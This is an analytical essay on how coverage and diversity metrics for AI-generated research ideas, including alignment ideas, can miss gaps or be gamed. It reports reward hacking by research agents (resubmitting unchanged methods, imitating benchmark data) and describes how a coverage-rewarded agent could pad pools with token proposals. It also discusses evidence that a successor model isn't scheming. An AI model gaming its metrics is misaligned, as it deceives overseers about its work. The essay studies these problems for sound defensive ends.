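Experts also disagree. In *TASTE*, safety researchers' estimated agreement about which of two proposals was better was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards among strongly confident judgements. Ratings of whole agendas might be more stable than these comparisons of individual proposals, but a coverage study should still recalculate its score with different experts' ratings to see how much it changes.

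### Measuring a field without a list

With embeddings, researchers can compare pools across a whole field without agreeing on its agendas. In the largest study of this kind, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified about 311,000 of them as using AI.

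The encoder SPECTER 2.0 turned each title and abstract into 768 numbers. In each discipline, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

$$\text{KE} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert,$$

where $p_i$ is the embedding of paper $i$ and $c$ is the average of all the embeddings in the batch. They call this the "knowledge extent". After 1,000 repetitions, the median was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

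The paper's abstract describes this as a 4.63% smaller "volume of scientific topics", but the figure is a difference in distance, not volume or the number of topics. Even on a flat map, a circle with a radius 4.63% shorter has about 9% less area. The measure also depends on a single paper in each batch, so a batch of 999 identical papers and one distant paper could have a larger knowledge extent than 1,000 papers spread evenly over a slightly smaller region. Hao and colleagues also found lower entropy for AI papers in every discipline, so the evidence of narrowing doesn't rest only on these outliers.

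The result is about scientists who use AI tools, not ideas that AI generates. Common tools in these papers included support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which analyse data but don't propose what to study. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which could explain the narrowing even if AI tools can generate varied ideas. They also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. The study excluded computer science, so it has little bearing on alignment research.

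Tang and Yang provide more relevant evidence because their AI agents wrote the ideas. They measured coverage against keywords from each field's research frontier in the following year. AI ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, compared with 36.5% for human papers that cited at least one of the same starting papers, even though the ideas and papers both averaged about 12 keywords. A similar test for alignment would not need an agreed list of agendas. But it would reward AI systems for anticipating what people do next, and an idea that people continued to neglect would get no credit, however good it was.

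## What can a coverage metric miss by construction?

Some omissions in a coverage score follow from what the metric counts, so they would remain even with unlimited ideas and a perfect labeller. Other errors can be reduced, since a larger pool lowers sampling noise and a better labeller misplaces fewer ideas. One way to identify an omission of the first kind is to find two pools that differ in some way that matters but that the metric could never score differently.

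### Categories that nobody listed

If a field has seven research agendas and the metric's reference list includes six, a pool of ideas that covers those six scores 100%, whether or not it also covers the seventh.

A coverage metric can't show which categories are missing from its list, and this is easiest to overlook when the list comes from the ideas under study. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each fitness-product idea and merged the descriptions into categories, which the researchers then revised. The 99 human participants covered all 28 final categories, but they may still have missed some kinds of fitness product, since a kind that nobody proposed had little chance of becoming a category.

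He and colleagues derived nine categories from 187 code edits in other systems' logs. These categories covered 96.4% of the edits, and an "other" category took the rest. A list naturally fits the examples it came from, so this figure is weak evidence that the categories would fit a new kind of work.

Philosophers of science discuss a similar problem with theories, which Kyle Stanford calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists usually accept a theory because it fits the evidence better than its known rivals, but that comparison leaves out rivals nobody has thought of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he gives the example of mechanics, which went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present theories. He argues that the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories, which nobody had conceived of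 yet. In his "New Induction", he concludes from many such cases that scientists today are probably also missing well-supported alternatives.

Taking 100% coverage to mean that nothing is left to try is the same mistake as treating the known theories as the only possible ones. The parallel is loose, because theories are rival explanations, while a field can pursue many agendas at once.

Philip Kitcher replied to this kind of argument by asking for an actual rival before giving up any confidence in a theory. That is reasonable for funding decisions, since a laboratory can't fund an agenda that nobody can describe, but it is no reason to call a list of agendas complete. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of an unconceived rival depends on social and historical facts, such as how the scientific community is structured and how much time has passed. Failing to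 find a missing agenda is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a list lacks an important agenda. If a varied group of researchers would notice such a gap 80% of the time and they find none, the chance falls to 17%. If ten copies of one model would together notice such a gap only 20% of the time and they find none, the chance falls only to 44%.

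The best partial remedy is to read the ideas that labellers mark "none of these", but an agenda that no source proposed won't appear there either. Labellers may also put an unfamiliar idea in the nearest familiar category, so it helps to read a sample from the ordinary categories too.

### Ideas beyond the human reference set

A metric that uses human ideas as its reference space doesn't need a list of categories, but it gives no credit for ideas that people haven't proposed. Two AI pools that each match 60 of 100 human ideas would both score 60%, even if the unmatched ideas in the first pool are nonsense and those in the second include ten workable approaches that are new to everyone.

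A coverage metric also misses gaps that humans and models share. In the study of preprints, authors proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of papers, so a model-generated pool with no null hypotheses could still match the human hypotheses for more than 99% of papers. If the authors had never proposed any, the same pool could score 100%.

*HindSight* scores an idea by the citations and venue of the later papers it resembles, so an idea that resembles none scores zero. Among 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature, those that a model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. *HindSight* concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. This may well be right, since many of the highly rated ideas that scored zero were vague. But an idea that went beyond what researchers pursued would also score zero, so the correlation alone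 can't distinguish between the two explanations. *HindSight* acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it as a drawback of measuring ideas against real research.

A better reference space would not depend on which ideas people have already had. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows how one might work in astronomy. A simple program looks for pairs of abstracts with conflicting results about the same object, such as one that reports a molecule in a planet's atmosphere and another that reports not finding it. Each conflict is an open question, whether or not anyone has proposed studying it. A coverage study could count how many of these conflicts a pool of ideas addresses, but it would still miss questions that don't arise from published results.

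### Ideas a source would never produce

Sampling estimates such as Chao1 leave out ideas that the source would never produce, whether the field contains ten of them or ten thousand.

One of Mao's methods collected the questions that authors explicitly leave for future work. It found 49 questions in 4,040 abstracts. That was all it could produce from them, yet other methods produced 125 questions each from the same literature.

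The source being sampled includes the prompt as well as the model. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o reached 89 combinations of categories in 99 plain sessions. When the researchers gave each session a random persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the same model reached 208, as many as the human participants. An estimate based only on the plain sessions could easily have missed many of these combinations.

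Comparing two sources helps. Suppose a field has 100 concepts and two independent sources each find 50 of them. They should have about 25 in common, and the usual ecological formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{50 \times 50}{25} = 100.$$

But if both sources can only produce the same 60 concepts, they will have about 42 in common, and the formula gives 60. The formula works only if the sources have different blind spots, and you can't tell from the overlap whether they do.

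### Choosing what counts as similar

A diversity score depends on which features of the ideas we choose to count. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that without such a choice, every pair of different objects is equally similar. This is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Three proposals aim to make a model more truthful. Proposal A filters the training data with a classifier, B does the same with human reviewers, and C uses a classifier to check the finished model's answers. A and B seem alike because both filter the training data, but A and C both use a classifier. Even B and C share a property, though an odd one, since neither filters training data automatically.

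In Watanabe's argument, every possible group of objects counts as a property. Three proposals form $2^3 = 8$ groups, including the empty one. Each pair shares two of them, the group with only that pair and the group with all three. With $n$ objects, each pair shares $2^{n-2}$ groups, because each of the other $n-2$ objects can be in or out. By this count, A is exactly as similar to B as it is to C. To get any other answer, someone has to decide that filtering the training data matters more than using a classifier, or the reverse.

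Nelson Goodman made a related point in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), with the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander might compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. A comparison can be exact once its purpose is fixed, so Goodman went too far in thinking that this made similarity almost useless as a scientific notion. In a 1977 model by the psychologist Amos Tversky, for instance, similarity rises with the weight of the features two objects share and falls with the weight of the features only one of them has. A laboratory short of human reviewers could weight automation heavily and count A and C as close.

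An encoder also weights some features more than others, but it learns this weighting in training, and the weighting is hard to inspect. General-purpose encoders give a lot of weight to topic and little to negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which relies mainly on topic. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about grant funding, identical except that one says "may" and the other "may very well", have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. A coverage metric could therefore count a proposal to show that a method works as a duplicate of one to show that it doesn't.

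Better training can fix part of this problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes encoders on examples written by a language model to make them more sensitive to negation and hedging. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that models that match text with images already encode negation in their text embeddings. Adding "not" moves an embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of its length. But if the embedding's length stays the same, the cosine similarity between the original and negated text is still about 0.95, so the usual comparison barely detects the change.

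The two proposals make opposite predictions, but one experiment could test both. They would count as two ideas for someone who wants varied hypotheses but might count as one for someone who wants varied experiments, even if the encoder represented negation perfectly.

The practical remedy is to use several encoders, preferably trained for different purposes, such as predicting citations and representing meaning. If they rank the pools differently, the result depends on the choice of features, and the researchers have to say which features they care about. If the rankings agree, the result is more secure, but it could still depend on something none of the encoders captures.

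### Assumptions that every idea shares

An assumption shared by every idea in a pool can't increase the distances between them. If each embedding is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, the shared part cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another. With cosine similarity, the shared part makes all the ideas look more alike, but so does an ordinary shared topic. An unstated assumption may not affect the embeddings at all.

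Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) illustrate why this matters for safety in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). All ten papers assume the same theory of how such agents behave. If that theory is wrong, they could all fail together, even if they use ten different methods and cover ten agendas.

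Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If the whole risk comes from an assumption they all share, the chance is 20%. The coverage and diversity scores are the same in both cases.

Bowkis and colleagues add that papers in a group can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. Suppose three studies each have an even chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong ones is always zero or two. Knowing whether one study is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is, but knowing this for any two determines the third. A score computed from pairs would miss this dependence even if it compared the studies' errors instead of their wording.

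The paper argues that AI research will have more of these hidden connections than human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. It doesn't measure this, and it also lists biases that human reviewers share. According to the paper, human judgement of whether a body of research is broad enough is systematically flawed, so asking experts whether a pool seems broad isn't a reliable check either.

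A partial remedy is to list what each result assumes and count, for each assumption, how many results would fail if it were false. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a map can only include assumptions somebody has noticed.

### Broad and narrow categories

A coverage score can depend on how finely the list divides agendas. Suppose a list has three broad agendas, each divided into ten narrow ones, and a pool has ideas in three of the narrow agendas under each broad one. The pool's coverage is 100% if we count broad agendas (3 of 3) and 30% if we count narrow ones (9 of 30).

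The choice between counting broad agendas and counting narrow ones can also reverse a ranking. For example, one pool might cover a single narrow agenda under each of three broad headings, while another covers all ten narrow agendas under one heading. The first pool then leads by 3 to 1 on broad agendas, and the second leads by 10 to 3 on narrow ones.

The fitness-product study shows how large the effect can be with real ideas. The plain GPT-4o pool covered 23 of the 28 categories that the human pool covered (82%), but only 43% as many combinations of categories. A reader who saw only the category count would think the model had nearly matched the human pool.

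Researchers can report coverage at several levels of detail and rely on a ranking only if it holds at all of them. This doesn't show which level matters. Someone deciding whether to start a new research programme may need the broad count, while a team trying to avoid duplicate experiments needs the narrow one. The finest level isn't neutral either, because if every idea has its own category, coverage is just the number of ideas.

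### One model in every role

A coverage metric can miss a topic when the same model generates the ideas, lists the agendas, and labels the proposals. Suppose the model generates no ideas about the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, omits those risks from its list of agendas, and labels a human proposal about them as red-teaming. The model's ideas then cover 100% of the list, and the human ideas look no broader.

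If a separate source handled each stage, and each had an independent 30% chance of missing the topic, all three would miss it about 3% of the time. With one model in all three roles, the figure could be as high as 30%. This problem partly affects Chen, Wen and Kirchner's work, since the model that did the research also drew up the method families.

Agreement between models is not a good check on whether labels are reliable. Mao had two human annotators, one of them a professional team, and five models judge whether later research had answered each of 90 questions. The two human annotators barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.17. The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, come from different companies and had a kappa of 0.60, which on its own would have suggested that the labels were fairly reliable. But the five models' kappas with the professional team were only 0.17 to 0.26.

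This shows that models from different companies can share a reading of the instructions that people don't share. It doesn't show that the models were wrong. Mao concludes that the labels were badly defined, because two careful people should have agreed more often.

The fitness-product study partly separated the roles, since GPT-4o generated and labelled the ideas but did not draw up the categories. The findings held when the researchers repeated the labelling with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the idea generation with two newer models. One model's quirks therefore probably did not produce the result, but all the models could still share a blind spot because they learned from similar text.

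Categories written by outsiders are a stronger check, especially if the outsiders haven't seen any of the ideas. People from a neighbouring field may list agendas that insiders take for granted or dismiss. But they can also miss distinctions that specialists need, and their training and reading overlap with everyone else's, so their list can't prove that nothing is missing.

### Vague proposals and tested results

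Most coverage scores count a category as reached once the pool contains an idea in it, however little substance it has. One idea in *HindSight* proposed a game-theoretic framework for multi-agent alignment. A model judge gave it 8 out of 10, but it matched none of the 27,589 later papers in the comparison. *HindSight* describes ideas like this as "grand but vague". A labeller would still have to count this idea as covering multi-agent safety.

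Mao's astronomy test gives an idea of how much this can matter. Several methods each produced 125 questions from literature published through 2020, mostly about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. GPT-4.1 then judged whether papers from 2021 to 2026 engaged with each question and whether they answered it.

| How the questions were made | Engaged | Answered | Named a specific object |
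|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 read abstracts and proposed questions | 96% | 15% | 5% |
| Random published claims put into a template | 73% | 11% | not given |
| Disagreements between papers put into a template | 77% | 25% | 100% |
| Disagreements between papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 95% |

GPT-4.1's own questions had the highest engagement, but later papers answered them only slightly more often than questions about random claims, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The questions were so broad that almost any paper in the field touched on them. Mao gives "How can we better understand exoplanet atmospheres?" as an example of a question that is certain to succeed in this way.

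The percentages depend heavily on the judge. When Mao swapped in papers retrieved for a different question, GPT-4.1 still reported engagement 20% of the time. But questions based on disagreements and worded by GPT-4.1 beat the model's own questions on answers with all three judge models Mao tried.

Reporting coverage separately for each stage of the work is a simple improvement. If a pool has ideas in all ten agendas on a list, a specific experiment in four and a completed test in one, its coverage is 100%, 40% and 10%. Mao's rubric for specificity gives an idea one point each for naming an object, making a measurable claim, and stating what would distinguish the possible answers. Even counting only completed tests doesn't show that a result is correct or that the test was worth running, and it makes agendas with slow experiments look neglected.

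### When the score becomes a target

Token ideas become a bigger problem once a system is rewarded for coverage. Suppose a pool has 100 proposals, all about post-training, which is one of six agendas. Adding a one-sentence idea for each of the other five raises coverage from 17% to 100%. Normalised entropy is harder to exploit because it rises only from 0 to 0.15, but a system could still raise it to 1 by writing 100 thin proposals for each of the other five.

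Agents sometimes look for such shortcuts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. A coverage target could be even easier to exploit. He et al. categorized each edit by keywords in its description. This works well when agents have no reason to choose their words to fit a category, but an agent rewarded for coverage could learn which words to use. Rewarding textual variety would be no safer, because the code edits in that study stayed varied as text while the agents repeated the same kinds of change.

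He and colleagues' coverage reweighting was less exposed to superficial edits, because the loop kept an edit only if it also improved the training score. Requiring each idea to pass a separate test like this is probably the best protection. A second taxonomy that the system never sees, used only for the final measurement, also helps. Neither works well for proposals that nobody has the time or money to test, which are the easiest to pad a pool with.

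### Testing ideas against later discoveries

Back-testing uses later discoveries as the reference space. Researchers give a source only the literature up to a cutoff date, freeze its ideas, and compare them with what scientists discovered afterwards. Some of those discoveries may belong to categories that nobody had listed at the cutoff, so back-testing can expose omissions that no list from the time would reveal. It can also show roughly how incomplete a list was. For example, the share of 2026 alignment papers that fit none of the agendas in Arb Research's 2025 review would give a rough measure of what the review left out.

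Mao's best example concerns the planet HD 209458 b, whose atmosphere seemed to contain surprisingly little water. A system working from papers published before 2021 produced a question that took the low value for granted. Before freezing the questions, people who knew the later literature edited this one to ask whether the value was real or an artefact of the analysis. By 2025, three independent analyses had found that it was an artefact. The edit makes the example less impressive. Mao writes that without it, the question could not have captured the later finding.

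Most back-tests also don't measure coverage as defined here, which is the share of later discoveries that a source anticipated. Mao uses the word for the share of a source's questions that later papers engaged with, so a source could score 100% even if all 125 of its questions were about one planet. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) comes closer by counting the topics in which its system produced at least one hypothesis that matched a later paper. The system did so in 36 of 50 topics, compared with 15 for a simpler version, but a single match is enough to cover a whole topic. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) credits at most one idea per later paper, so a source can't gain credit by rewording the same idea.

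*Reconstruction* (2026) sets a narrower task, in which a model tries to recover a published paper's idea from that paper's references. The choice of references is a strong clue, so a model could do well on this test even if it would never have searched that part of the field without help.

A model's training data may already include the discoveries it is supposed to anticipate, even if the researchers give it only old papers. *HindSight* used papers published after June 2023 to test a model whose training data ran to December 2023. The model could therefore have been trained on some of the test papers, although *HindSight* describes the six months between the two dates as a safety margin.

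Leakage seems to have a small effect in practice, at least for broad questions. Mao repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. Later papers answered 14.7% of GPT-4.1's questions for the three cutoffs inside its training period and 16.0% for the 2024 cutoff, when those papers couldn't have been in its training data. *IdeaTaste* compared models released in 2026 with two whose training data ended earlier. The older pair matched the content of 2026 papers better, averaging 3.10 against 1.68, the opposite of what leakage would produce. However, the models differ in many other ways, and a model may memorize a specific discovery more easily than a broad theme.

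The safe approach is to test a model only on discoveries made after its training data ends, but there are few of these for the newest models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs for some experiments, since there is more finished research to test them on. Results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. Mao has frozen 200 questions from four methods, dated August 2026, to compare with papers from 2027 to 2030. That avoids leakage completely, but the models will be several years old when the results arrive.

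A back-test still needs a rule for deciding when an idea matches a discovery, so it has the same problems as other metrics based on similarity. In *HindSight*, nearly every idea matched something at a similarity threshold of 0.93, and the system that searched the literature scored on average 1.1 times as high as the system that didn't. At a threshold of 0.965, it scored 3.8 times as high.

AI agents may miss a discovery because they lacked information rather than because they have a blind spot. The human authors in *IdeaTaste* could read other work from 2026, which the AI agents could not, so some discoveries may have depended on a result that didn't exist at the cutoff. A good idea can also go unmatched because nobody can test it yet. One of Mao's questions, about carbon dioxide on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1, had to wait for the James Webb Space Telescope, and would have counted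 as ignored if the launch had been delayed by a few more years.

Later papers, like any human reference set, can't be used to detect a direction that everyone neglected. This problem could get worse as more scientists use language models to choose their projects. Their papers would then resemble the models' ideas partly because the models had suggested them, and a back-test would mistakenly score this resemblance as foresight.
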